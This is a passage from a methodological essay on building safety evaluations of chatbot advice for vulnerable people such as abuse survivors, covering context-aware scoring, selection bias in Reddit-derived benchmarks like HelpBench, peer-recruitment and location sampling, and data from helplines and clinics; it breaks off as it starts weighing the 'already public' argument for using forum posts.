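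Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, scored the content of answers instead. They gave six models 14,000 scenarios, with and without ten facts about the user, such as age, mental health and history of self-harm. Adding the facts raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Part of that increase comes from the scoring method, because one of the three criteria was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly tailor an answer to circumstances it doesn't know.

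*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found that context-aware scoring of real conversations raised the share of answers rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points in the four countries studied. But giving the model more context is not always safer, because personal background can lead it to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one, as *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes.

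### Testing a prompt together with a person

Evaluators should define each test case as a prompt together with the person sending it. The question about losing weight needs at least two test cases, because a good answer for a healthy runner differs from a good answer for the girl recovering from anorexia. An evaluator who stores only the prompt can't score the girl's case.

Pairing six questions with nine profiles in each of eight themes gives 432 possible combinations. These are far from independent, because all the high-vulnerability results in Kempermann and colleagues' study depend on 24 invented people.

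The pairs also need realistic weights, because people with a problem tend to ask about it. Suppose that 1% of users are recovering from an eating disorder and that they ask about losing weight five times as often as everyone else. Their share of those questions is then

(0.01 × 5) ÷ (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 4.8%

An evaluator who gave them a weight of 1% would underestimate the danger of a bad answer almost fivefold.

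Invented profiles put nobody at risk, but they miss people whom professionals never see or don't think of. A financial adviser may know little about people who can't afford one. Real profiles would fix some of this, but they could expose the people they describe. A prompt about debt reveals little about its sender, but adding age, occupation, religion, location and family situation might identify one person. Evaluators can limit this risk by recording only the facts that change the right answer. For the girl, that means the history of anorexia and perhaps her age, but not her city or her church.

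### What a model can fairly be blamed for

A context-aware score measures how dangerous a response is to the user, not whether the model is at fault. The chatbot had no access to the girl's history of anorexia, and a developer might reasonably object to a test that fails a model for missing a fact that only the judge was given.

But some hidden facts are foreseeable. Anyone who publicly answers questions about dieting should expect some readers to have had an eating disorder, and a warning to them takes one sentence. It is fair to blame a model for omitting that warning or placing it after the instructions that could cause harm, but not for missing a rare allergy that nobody mentioned and few advisers would ask about.

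Evaluators could separate danger from fault by giving a good professional the same question without the profile. A judge who can see the profile would then score both the professional's answer and the model's. If the professional's answer got 4 for the girl and the model's got 3, the model would be at fault for one point. The professional would have lost points mainly because they didn't know her. Developers need the fault score to decide what to train, but anyone deciding whether to offer the chatbot to teenagers also needs the danger score, because an answer can injure someone even when the model isn't at fault.

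A model that lacks a fact can also ask for it. Wu and colleagues' program asks an average of 2.7 questions before it answers, and it improved safety scores by up to 31.6%. A written profile can supply any fact on request, but a real person may refuse, lie or have to put the phone away. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave open when users need one complete answer and when questions about the missing facts would serve them better.

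A clarifying question should count as a success only if the reply could change the advice and the user can safely wait for it. Otherwise a model could pass by answering everything with a question. The question should also come before the advice. The chatbot invited the father to share his debts and savings only after giving him a full plan, which he might have followed without replying.

The model should give the woman with the tracker the warnings about her partner in its first message, before it asks whether he lives with her, because her reply would give him more to find. An evaluator should score the exchange twice, once with her reply and once as if she saw only the first message.

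## Selection bias towards people who post in public

An evaluator can include the question about the tracker in an evaluation set only if they can find it. Public forums are the easiest place to look. HelpBench and Kempermann and colleagues' experiment both began with posts from Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of volunteer-moderated communities ("subreddits"). But the people who post there are self-selected, and the resulting bias can be large.

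### From a need to a dataset

The woman's question reaches a dataset only if seven conditions are met. First, she needs a device that nobody else checks. If her partner checks her phone, she has to borrow one or find a public computer. This condition also excludes people who share a phone with their family, whether or not anyone is abusing them.

A person has to recognise a problem before she can post about it. If she thinks her partner turns up wherever she goes by coincidence, she has no question to ask. Illness can also go unrecognised for years. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites a median delay of 3.5 years before people with bipolar disorder seek help. Forums may therefore hold few questions from people at an early stage.

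Public posts also leave out victims who are too afraid to write them. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why victims of technology-facilitated abuse avoid formal help, including privacy, stigma, and fear of retaliation or of not being believed. An anonymous forum makes shame easier to bear, but a woman's partner might still recognise her story.

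Ahmed and colleagues studied 6,362 Reddit users who had posted in popular communities about subjects such as films and cooking, and found that 12.4% had also posted in one of ten mental-health communities. Patterns of activity, such as how often people posted and in how many communities, were better predictors of who would do this than the words of their earlier posts. This suggests that asking for help in public depends partly on how someone uses the site, and not only on need. The sample excluded people who read Reddit without ever posting.

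To be represented, a user has to write in a language that the evaluator collects, usually English. This requirement can exclude much of the material. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 3.2 million chatbot conversations and searched only the 1.6 million in English.

A post can be collected for an evaluation set only if it stays online. A moderator may remove it for breaking a rule, or a user may delete hers before her partner comes home. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025), a study of surveillance at work, excluded deleted and removed posts. It also excluded posts with fewer comments than was typical for the community, so questions that nobody answered tended to be left out. An evaluator could try to recover deleted posts from an archive, but someone who deleted a post out of fear has an especially strong claim to be left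 alone.

A keyword search finds only posts that contain the evaluator's search terms. Sum and colleagues searched for seven terms, including "monitor", "spy" and "bossware", and got 9,362 posts, of which only 783 were relevant. Checking the results by hand removed the false hits, but it couldn't recover a post such as "my boss knows when I go to the toilet", which contains none of the terms. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cut 28,058 posts to 4,438, largely by requiring the name of a chatbot. Such filters favour people who know what a technology is called over, for example, a woman who writes "he always knows where I am" and may never have heard the word "stalkerware".

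Finally, the post has to pass a classifier, a program that sorts relevant posts from irrelevant ones. Tabassum and colleagues had language models extract questions from 3,267 posts on a stalking forum and discard those that seemed to come from abusers or weren't about technology. This left 2,797 questions from 1,830 posts. Two researchers checked the questions extracted from 40 posts and found that those from five posts missed at least one of the writer's main needs.

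Modest disadvantages at each step multiply. A person with a 90% chance of getting through each of the seven steps has a 48% chance of reaching the dataset. With a 70% chance at each step, the figure is 8%.

### The size of the bias

Selection distorts an average only if the people who are likelier to post also tend to have better or worse outcomes. Let *p* be a person's chance of posting and *y* the outcome, such as the chance that a chatbot would give that person bad advice. Likelier posters count for more in a sample of posts, so the posters' average outcome is the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*. Subtracting the population's average outcome gives

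posters' average − population average = covariance of *p* and *y* ÷ average of *p*

The covariance is the average of *p* × *y* minus the average of *p* times the average of *y*. It is zero if posting and outcome are unrelated, and negative if people who are more likely to post get bad advice less often.

Suppose that there are 1,000 survivors, of whom 800 are closely monitored, and that nobody posts more than once:

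| | Closely monitored | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of posting | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| Expected posts | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Would get bad advice | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| Posts that would get bad advice | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

An evaluator who puts the 30 posted questions to the chatbot would expect 5.4 bad answers, or 18%. The true rate among survivors is 34%. The formula gives the same gap. The average of *p* × *y* is 0.0054, and the product of the averages is 0.03 × 0.34 = 0.0102, so

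(0.0054 − 0.0102) ÷ 0.03 = −0.16

or 16 percentage points too low.

Collecting more posts doesn't reduce the bias. If the evaluator found 3,000 posts from 100,000 survivors with the same habits, the expected result would still be 18%. The margin of error would shrink from about 14 points to 1.4, so the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong figure. The bias would also stay the same if every survivor became twice as likely to post, because the covariance and the average chance of posting would both double.

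Reweighting does help if the evaluator knows which posters are monitored and what share of all survivors they make up. Monitored women are 80% of survivors but wrote only 8 of the 30 posts, so each of their posts should count three times. The other 22 posts should count 3/11 each:

(3.2 × 3 + 2.2 × 3/11) ÷ 30 = 34%

This figure is based on only eight posts from monitored women, so its margin of error is about 27 points. More scraping would help here, because 3,000 posts would reduce the margin to under three points.

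The correction also assumes that monitored women who post resemble monitored women who don't. Those who post may have a friend's phone to use and a safe place to go, and so get bad advice only 25% of the time. The reweighted estimate would then be 22% instead of 34%, and the evaluator would see nothing wrong with it.

If 800 of 1,000 survivors are monitored and never post, all the posts come from the other 200. An estimate based on those posts might put the rate of bad advice at 10%, but the true rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if no monitored woman would get bad advice, to 82%, if all of them would. Only information from outside the forum can narrow that range, for example from respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know.

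### Four million requests for help

In a real study, the evaluator rarely knows how likely anyone is to post, but some of the losses are visible. In *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026) searched more than two billion posts from 2021 to 2025 and found 4.08 million requests for help from 2.7 million users. An earlier version of this dataset, with about three million requests up to 2024, supplied the questions for HelpBench.

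Nine researchers read 800 posts to agree on a definition of a request for advice. The writer had to want advice and be facing a problem, be trying to prevent one, or know someone who was facing one. An implicit plea such as "I'm freaking out" was enough to show that the writer wanted advice. The team then labelled 2,000 posts by hand and used 1,500 of them to train a version of Google's Gemini model. On 300 posts held back for testing, the model found 93% of the real requests. In a later check of 322 posts that the model had picked out across Reddit, 93% were real requests.

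Running the model on every post would have cost too much, so the researchers dropped posts of under 100 characters, almost a quarter of the total, and communities with fewer than 1,000 posts. They tried the model on 100 posts from each of the 117,390 remaining communities and kept the 6,774 where it found at least one request. By January 2026, 1,349 of these were private, quarantined or banned, and the researchers left them out, partly to protect the people who had posted there. They then ran the model on all 118 million posts in the other 5,425 communities.

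These shortcuts were sensible, but they could easily exclude the people this kind of evaluation needs. "My husband tracks my phone, what do I do" is well under 100 characters. If one post in a hundred in a community asks for such help, a sample of 100 posts has a 37% chance of containing none. Private communities may include survivors' groups, which have good reason to stay private.

Most requests were spread across communities that mainly discussed other topics. Only 205 communities devoted more than a quarter of their posts to such requests, and together they supplied 30% of the total. An evaluator who searched only security forums would miss the requests on r/relationship_advice, 86% of which were about harassment.

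Across the whole dataset, 29% of requests concerned scams, 21% accounts and passwords, 19% privacy tools, and 11% harassment, including stalking and abuse by partners. Some posts counted under several topics. In the 250 posts that the researchers read closely, 66% of the writers wanted to understand what was happening, 40% wanted to know what to do, and 19% wanted comfort or reassurance. An evaluation set of only "how do I" questions would therefore leave out much of what people asked.

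Thomas and colleagues warn against treating the topic shares as a ranking of problems. The classifier may make more mistakes on some topics than on others, and the hand-labelled posts may be biased. The collection may be incomplete, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young and American. The study covers only the first post in each discussion, so it misses details that people added when someone replied. Self-censorship and community rules also affect who posts and what they post about.

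Self-censorship alone could make a problem look considerably less common than it is. If people with a harassment problem were a third as likely to post as people with other problems, an 11% share of posts would correspond to about 27% of the people who needed help.

### Who uses Reddit

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 and found that a quarter of them ever use Reddit. The share varied widely between groups:

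| US adults | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| College graduates | 36% |
| High school or less | 12% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 36% |
| Income under $30,000 | 16% |
| Suburban | 29% |
| Rural | 16% |
| Men | 27% |
| Women | 23% |

Someone over 65 who loses money to a scam is unlikely to be on Reddit, although scams are the most common topic in Thomas and colleagues' data. The victims' children may post about some of these cases, but they would describe them differently and might not know everything.

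The figures cover adults who use the site, whether or not they post on it, and the survey excluded teenagers and people outside the United States. We also can't tell from them how biased a particular evaluation is. If a chatbot answered graduates and non-graduates equally well, the shortage of non-graduates would not distort its average score. But a sample that matched the population on age, income and education could still contain hardly any women whose partners read their phones.

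Evaluators could reweight posts by characteristics such as the writer's age and income, but most posts don't state them. Guessing them from the text would introduce new errors, and building profiles of people who posted anonymously would make those people easier to identify.

### Writing to strangers and writing to a chatbot

Even a representative sample of forum posts might be a poor sample of chatbot prompts. A person who writes to a forum usually explains the situation to strangers who may reply hours later. With a chatbot, the same person can type a few words and add the rest when asked. The woman with the tracker might tell a forum that her ex has a key to her car and pays for her phone, but type only "find tracker in car" to a chatbot.

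If people tell chatbots less than they write in forum posts, the posts would tend to make models look safer than they are, because they supply facts that real prompts leave out. Kempermann and colleagues found that such facts raised the safety scores of answers to highly vulnerable users. It is not clear from existing comparisons whether people do tell chatbots less.

The most direct comparison comes from customer service. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a language model to score messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but there was no significant difference in how informative, clear or emotional they were. This supports a difference in style but not in how much people disclose. However, customers with a missing parcel have little to hide, and a live chat with a company is quite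 different from a public forum.

Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting customers' messages to chatbots in the style of messages to human agents. A model trained on conversations between humans then became 1.9% worse at identifying what the customers wanted, perhaps because the rewriting removed useful details. Evaluators who rewrite messages to humans in the style of messages to chatbots could have the same problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this rewriting for HelpBench, for example by removing greetings such as "Hey guys".

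People change their style between forums too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares posts by 14,040 people who had written in both venting and advice communities. Their language was about a third of a standard deviation more tentative when they wanted advice. An evaluation set built only from advice posts may therefore make people sound more hesitant than they would elsewhere.

Public posts may differ from chatbot conversations in subject as well as style. Kim and colleagues found 14,727 prompts about security and privacy in their chatbot conversations, and 336 of these (2.3%) concerned harassment and online safety. On Reddit, the share for harassment was 11%. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues counted coding tasks and exam questions as well as requests for help, and had removed conversations flagged as toxic, which may have included descriptions of abuse. The conversations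 also came from people who used a chatbot on a site for AI developers, who were probably more interested in technology than most. People who donate their chat histories to researchers are self-selected too.

Some prompts have no real equivalent on a forum. Kim and colleagues cite a user who asked a chatbot to write an appeal to Google to unblock an account. Other people tell chatbots things they would find hard to tell a person. In *A Conditional Companion*, a 2026 interview study, people with mental health disorders said they raised subjects such as sexual anxiety with a chatbot because they struggled to discuss them with a therapist or doctor. They were comparing the chatbot with people they knew or saw in person, so they might have been equally frank on an anonymous forum.

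Health questions to chatbots are also often vague, because people expect the chatbot to ask for whatever it needs. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) finds that benchmarks tend to assume clear and complete questions. One of them labelled questions that needed clarification "unanswerable". An evaluator who selects only forum posts with enough detail for a full answer would repeat this mistake.

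*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that prompts vary over time, between groups of users and between regions, so there is no single chatbot style to copy. A better test of the forum's influence would have the same people describe the same problem to a forum and to a chatbot. Volunteers could do this with minor problems at little risk, but the results might not apply to people who are afraid.

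The people who post may also change as chatbots spread. Thomas and colleagues found that requests peaked at 102,000 in January 2025 and declined later that year, and they speculate that some people had turned to chatbots. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities and ruled out a drop in posts of more than 3.4% after ChatGPT's release. Its main comparison ends in May 2023, so it doesn't cover the later decline.

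The number of posts could also stay steady while the people writing them change. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect the posting histories of individual accounts because their sample included communities for abuse survivors and people in crisis, who could be identified from those histories. Without the histories, the study leaves open whether the people most afraid of judgement have moved to chatbots.

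### When posters are enough

Evaluators who only want to find failures could argue that this bias doesn't matter. In the invented case, eight of the 30 posts come from monitored women, each with a 40% chance of getting bad advice. The chance that all eight would get good advice is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The evaluator would almost certainly find the problem but would badly underestimate its size.

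Tabassum and colleagues put questions from a stalking forum to three general chatbots and two built for survivors, and found damaging advice in 19.6% of the answers they checked for accuracy. Every chatbot gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation. The researchers don't assume that the forum represents all victims, and they decline to use it to estimate how common each kind of abuse is.

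The reply holds only if the posts include the circumstances that make an answer dangerous. If no monitored women post, or none who post mention the monitoring, an evaluator may not notice that a model fails to warn about it. Evaluators who rely on public posts can therefore report the failures they find, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe for people who don't post.

Relying on public posts can also lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose that a second chatbot gives bad advice to 20% of monitored survivors and 30% of the others. It would do worse than the first chatbot on the 30 posts, giving bad advice in 27% of cases compared with 18%. But it would do better among all 1,000 survivors, with a rate of 22% compared with 34%. A developer who relied on the posts would choose the first chatbot, which would give bad advice to 120 more survivors.

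## Sampling people who do not post

To avoid choosing the worse chatbot, a developer has to learn something about the survivors who never post. Public health researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how common HIV is among people who inject drugs, because nobody has a list of them. The researchers can reach these people through acquaintances or at places where they gather. Evaluators of AI models have instead mostly collected questions through organisations that already serve the people concerned.

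### Recruiting through acquaintances

In respondent-driven sampling, which Heckathorn introduced in 1997, participants recruit one another:

1. Researchers choose a few members of the population as "seeds". *Our health counts*, a survey of Inuit in Ottawa, started with eight.
2. Each seed takes part and gets a small, fixed number of coupons to pass on to acquaintances in the same population.
3. Anyone who brings a coupon to the study can take part and gets coupons too. The limit on coupons stops one popular person from filling the sample with friends.
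4. Each participant tells the researchers how many members of the population they know. This number is their network size.
5. The researchers weight each participant by one over their network size.

Participants usually earn one reward for taking part and another for each person they recruit. As *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling* explains, they recruit by handing out coupons instead of giving researchers their friends' names, which makes it easier to include people whose friends would otherwise protect them by not naming them.

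The weights correct for the fact that well-connected people have more chances to receive a coupon. If everyone kept passing coupons to random acquaintances, the coupons would eventually travel along every tie equally often. A person with 20 ties would then receive four times as many coupons as a person with five.

Suppose that eight survivors of abuse take part. Four belong to group A, whose phones nobody checks, and know 10, 10, 20 and 20 other survivors. The four in group B live under close watch and know five each. Group A makes up half of the sample, but its estimated share of the population is

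(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/20) ÷ (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 4 × 1/5) = 0.3 ÷ 1.1 = 27%

If a chatbot gives bad advice to 10% of group A and 40% of group B, the unweighted rate of bad advice is 25% and the weighted rate is 32%.

The correction can be much larger in practice. *Feasibility of Recruiting a Diverse Sample* describes a survey of 430 men who have sex with men in Nanjing. Men with fewer than six contacts made up 27% of the sample but an estimated 67% of the population.

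An evaluator could ask each recruit for a question they have asked a chatbot, or one they wanted to ask but didn't dare to, which no forum or chat log would contain. If each recruit gives one prompt, the weighted result represents people rather than questions, so a woman who asks for help every day counts as much as one who asked once. To represent questions, the evaluator would also have to multiply each person's weight by how often they ask.

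### How far to trust the estimates

Volz and Heckathorn (2008) set out this way of weighting in *Probability based estimation theory for respondent driven sampling*. It built on work by Salganik and Heckathorn (2004), who also used the pattern of recruitment between groups. Both approaches give estimates whose bias disappears as the sample grows, but only "under limited conditions", according to *New Survey Questions and Estimators for Network Clustering with Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2016).

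Participants and the people they recruit must know each other, and chains of acquaintances must connect the whole population. Participants must choose at random whom to give their coupons to and report their network size correctly. Recruitment chains must also be long enough that the choice of seeds no longer affects the sample, which Heckathorn puts at about four waves.

Recruits who know the study is about chatbots would probably not hand out their coupons at random. A survivor might give hers to friends who are good with phones, and their questions would differ from those of friends who aren't.

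People struggle to report their network size accurately. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021), in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics*, collected data on 36,547 participants in 53 samples and found that reported network sizes were imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts. Mistakes about small networks can distort estimates more. If one woman in group B reported knowing one other survivor instead of five, her weight would rise from 0.2 to 1, and group A's estimated share would fall from 27% to 16%.

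The estimates can also vary widely from one sample to the next, because friends resemble each other and a chain of referrals may stay within one circle. Goel and Salganik (2010) simulated the method on 85 known networks. According to the review *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, they found that the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample and the usual confidence intervals were misleadingly narrow. The survey in Ottawa had planned for a variance only twice that of a simple random sample. The Nanjing study estimated ratios between 1.8 and 3.0, which may be too low if its formulas understated the variance as the usual ones did in the simulation.

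For an evaluator with 200 prompts and a failure rate of 30%, the margin of error would be 14 to 20 points instead of 6. Even an estimate this rough can be useful. In the invented example where monitored survivors never post, forum posts could only narrow the true rate of bad advice to between 2% and 82%. If coupons reached those women, 200 prompts would put the rate at about 34%, plus or minus 15 to 21 points.

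The method could also help an evaluator who gets the prompts elsewhere. A survey that used it could estimate what share of survivors are closely monitored, and the evaluator needs that estimate to reweight forum posts. It couldn't show what share of all chatbot users are survivors, because the chains include only survivors.

No published evaluation set for language models appears to have used respondent-driven sampling, although the method is well established. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* counted 642 academic articles on it. The nearest work in computing, such as *Hidden Populations in Software Engineering* (2024), concerns surveys.

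### When recruitment by peers is dangerous

Respondent-driven sampling needs people who know each other, and abusers often cut their victims off from everyone. A survivor who knows no other survivor will never receive a coupon, and weighting cannot correct for her absence. If a survivor does get a coupon, her partner may find it in her bag. The friend who offers it has to know or guess that she is being abused, and may also be close to her partner. The reward for recruiting may also lead a participant who needs the money to press a frightened friend to come.

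Any list of participants is a danger to undocumented migrants, and respondent-driven sampling also records who recruited whom. Researchers can use anonymous codes on the recruitment coupons, but if one person's name leaks, it may lead to the others.

The method is better suited to people who already meet and talk about the subject of the evaluation, such as couriers who discuss how an app tracks them. For isolated survivors, an evaluator should look for a recruitment method that doesn't depend on acquaintances.

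### Sampling places and times

In time-location sampling, researchers list the places and times at which members of a population gather, choose some of these slots at random, and invite the people who turn up. They also ask how often each person comes. Someone who visits a food bank four times a month is four times as likely to be there as someone who visits once, so researchers give the more frequent visitor a quarter of the weight.

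A public library would be a useful place to collect prompts, because people without a private device use the computers there. The sample would miss anyone who is housebound or whose partner doesn't let them go out alone. People may also avoid asking embarrassing questions when a stranger is waiting for the computer.

Approaching people in public can reveal private information about them. If researchers in the lobby of a shared building invited only the patients of its HIV clinic, everyone there would learn who the patients were. Inviting every visitor and asking about their circumstances in private would lower that risk, but the researchers would need longer to find the people they need.

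### Questions that reach helplines, clinics and field workers

Helplines, shelters, clinics, legal-aid desks and community health workers hear questions that people would never post online. They have already earned some trust and can often judge whether it is safe to contact someone. But they know only the people who come to them, and they may change the questions before passing them on.

Some of these services handle far more questions than an evaluator could collect by interview. In Kenya, pregnant women and new mothers can text questions in English or Swahili to PROMPTS, a service that works on basic phones. By February 2025 it was receiving about 12,000 questions a day, according to IDRC's *Scaling health care access pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* reports that software answers roughly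 86% of messages and passes the rest to staff. An evaluator who collected only the staff's conversations would miss most of the questions.

Several teams have built evaluation sets with the help of such organisations. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical questions that community health workers in Rwanda recorded by voice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios collected from nurses in Kenya. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal health charity. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations about the health questions they hear,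 then paid people to write similar ones.

| | Who worded the questions | Collected | Used to test models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutunda and colleagues | 101 community health workers | 7,143 | 506 | Kinyarwanda, English |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | 145 nurses | 7,606 | 507 | English |
| Khullar and colleagues | Mothers, pregnant women and carers | About 133,000 conversations | 3,153 | English, Nepali, five Indian languages |
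| Hamna and colleagues | 15 paid data workers | 1,590 | 810 | Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam |

The models answered the health workers' questions very well. In Rwanda, senior doctors gave Gemini-2 and GPT-4o about 4.5 points out of 5, and scored local general practitioners 0.8 points below Gemini-2. Answers in Kinyarwanda scored only 0.15 points lower than answers in English, although one of the five models couldn't produce usable Kinyarwanda. In Kenya, the models scored between 4.2 and 4.7 for not omitting critical information, compared with 2.6 for clinicians.

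The comparison with clinicians may make the models look better than they are. The Rwandan doctors seemed to prefer long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. More than half of the Kenyan clinicians had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop.

Messages that users had written themselves were harder. Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort them into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages too vague to classify. Four leading models recognised only about two thirds of the emergencies. In a check, two sets of human labels agreed on only 87.5% of messages, so some of these misses may reflect doubtful labels.

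Most of the Hindi and Telugu messages were in Latin letters instead of the languages' own scripts. The models did worse on such messages, mainly on routine questions, though Khullar and colleagues call the weaker performance a critical safety blind spot. Across the Indian languages and Nepali, the four models recognised 65% of emergencies in Latin letters and 67% in native script. For non-emergencies the figures were 67% and 83%, largely because the models called more of the Latin-letter messages too vague.

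Scores can be unreliable even when the questions are realistic. Hamna and colleagues found that LLM judges gave almost every answer top marks, and that their scores barely correlated with those of Indian raters (about 0.13).

### What intermediaries filter out and rewrite

The Rwandan health workers attended a one-day workshop, where trainers taught them to describe the patient's situation, the background, their own assessment and what they had done or recommended. They had to include essentials such as the patient's age and sex. Nurses then rejected 1,534 questions, or 21%, for not following this format, lacking information or having poor audio. The nurses didn't record which reason applied to each question. Kenyan clinicians also removed scenarios they considered incomplete.

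These rules make sense for comparing answers to clear questions. But they remove the incomplete accounts that a worried user would give a chatbot, so the sets can't be used to test whether a model notices that something important is missing.

Rutunda and colleagues call their questions real. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which reuses them, describes the health workers as "simulating requests" for support. "Simulating" seems more accurate, because the workers recorded typical cases for the study and were not seeking help during a visit.

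The Rwandan set also lacks patients' own words. Bayizere (2026) points out in *KinyaMed* that it records what a health worker asks a clinician, not what a patient tells the health worker. Bayizere had already seen how much wording matters when a Kinyarwanda speaker read the project's first set of invented complaints and found them grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. The complaints lacked, for example, the borrowed words for malaria, blood pressure and sugar that people use in conversation.

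Tidying users' messages can also raise a model's score. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the Latin-letter messages into native script, Qwen3's overall score rose from 70.5% to 78.0%. An organisation that corrected its users' spelling before sharing their messages would hide this weakness from the evaluator.

Some subjects almost disappear by the time an evaluation set is built. Only 72 of the 5,609 questions that passed the Rwandan screening concerned gender-based violence. A random sample of 524 would contain about seven of them, and a model that answered all seven well could still fail on up to 35% of such questions. Mwaniki and colleagues sampled each subject separately and so had 46 scenarios about emergency care after gender-based violence. A model that answered all 46 well could still fail on up to 6%. But nurses wrote these scenarios, and they can write only about violence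 they recognise or that patients tell them about.

Two of the organisations gave Hamna and colleagues messages that real users had sent to their chatbots. The researchers removed duplicates and generic or unintelligible messages, and data workers adapted 780 of the rest into the three languages. But the researchers tested the models only on the 810 questions that the workers had made up. The workers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. The organisations serve many people who are poor or live in rural areas, but those people influenced the tested questions only indirectly.

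Evaluators could limit these losses by asking intermediaries to keep the original wording beside any edited version and to note why they reject a question. Vague questions should stay in the set. Evaluators could also let people type their own questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), community members and female health volunteers in Nepal each spent about half an hour with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5.

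Raw wording is riskier to share, though, because its details may identify the patient. Some people may also stop calling a helpline if they learn that it passes on their questions. The two Indian organisations shared messages only with their users' informed consent. Rutunda and colleagues published 524 questions and gave the full set to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government health agency. Other researchers can apply for access to the full set, and the decision depends on whether Rwandans would benefit.

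### Questions from refugees

Legal-aid workers hear what refugees ask, but the evaluations published so far seem to rely on questions that researchers wrote. Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) built a prototype chatbot for asylum questions and tested it in several languages. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used 60 scenarios to test programs that check a chatbot's answers. Thirty were in English and the rest were Farsi translations of them, so the set covers only 30 situations. Some scenarios represent officials who decide asylum claims rather than the people who make them.

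Reports by human rights organisations are a less direct source. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) used them to write 400 messages in the voice of people whose options are limited by war, statelessness or similar conditions. An LLM judge rated 15 models, and every model scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for advising on it. Scores for whether the person could act on the advice were 24% lower on average than scores for understanding. No model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5 for safety.

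Writing messages from reports spares refugees any contact with researchers, but it can't include situations that nobody has documented. Iranmanesh and colleagues asked 57 people from 37 countries to read a sample of the messages and say who might have written them. The readers recognised the intended situation in 94.5% of cases, but they had been recruited through university communities for international students, which were unlikely to include many stateless people or bonded labourers. They could confirm that a message sounded plausible, but most probably couldn't say what someone in that position would have asked instead.

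## Using posts from public forums as prompts

Forum posts leave out many of the people evaluators most need to hear from, but they contain real questions, and evaluators can collect them without contacting anyone. HelpBench is a good example of how to turn them into prompts. Researchers who use posts this way usually argue that the posts are already public, but that alone doesn't show that using them is acceptable.

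### How HelpBench turned posts into prompts

Meiklejohn and colleagues started from about three million Reddit posts and wanted 50 questions on each of nine topics. They drew 100 posts at random from each topic, and two researchers screened them, either of whom could reject a post. They left out posts that had no clear question, asked only for emotional support, ran over 1,000 characters or gave too little information for a complete answer.

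Each topic in HelpBench had to include at least ten short, ten medium and ten long questions. At least ten had to come from people trying to understand something, and at least ten from people who wanted to know what to do. At least ten had to mention a precaution the writer had already taken, and at least ten had to mention none. These minimums are meant to ensure that the set covers a range of questions, rather than to match how common each kind is. Scams, for example, accounted for 29% of the requests for help on Reddit but make up a ninth of HelpBench.

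The exclusions particularly affect vulnerable users. They would leave out a post by a woman who writes three angry paragraphs about an ex who keeps finding her but never asks a question, or by one who is too frightened to explain her situation properly.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post as a message to a chatbot. Its instructions were to keep the meaning and approximate length, use different words and a different, informal style, and drop anything the writer had added after other users replied. The researchers corrected each version by hand and, where possible, removed or changed names, ages and other details.

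One expert wrote the factual part of each rubric, using product documentation, tests and sometimes a draft by Gemini, and another expert checked it. All the experts had more than ten years' experience in the field. The researchers then asked 18 models every question five times, which produced 40,500 answers.

The average score, 82% both overall and for questions about harassment, hides the most critical failures, which came in at-risk contexts such as domestic abuse. One model advised a person hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop, on the grounds that abusers rarely go to shops at midday. In answers about stalking, models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation. Overall, 14% of answers scored below 65%, but the share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

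### The "already public" argument

The argument for using posts without permission has three premises:

- The posts are public.
- Anyone may use what is public without asking.
- Using the posts as prompts adds no harm.

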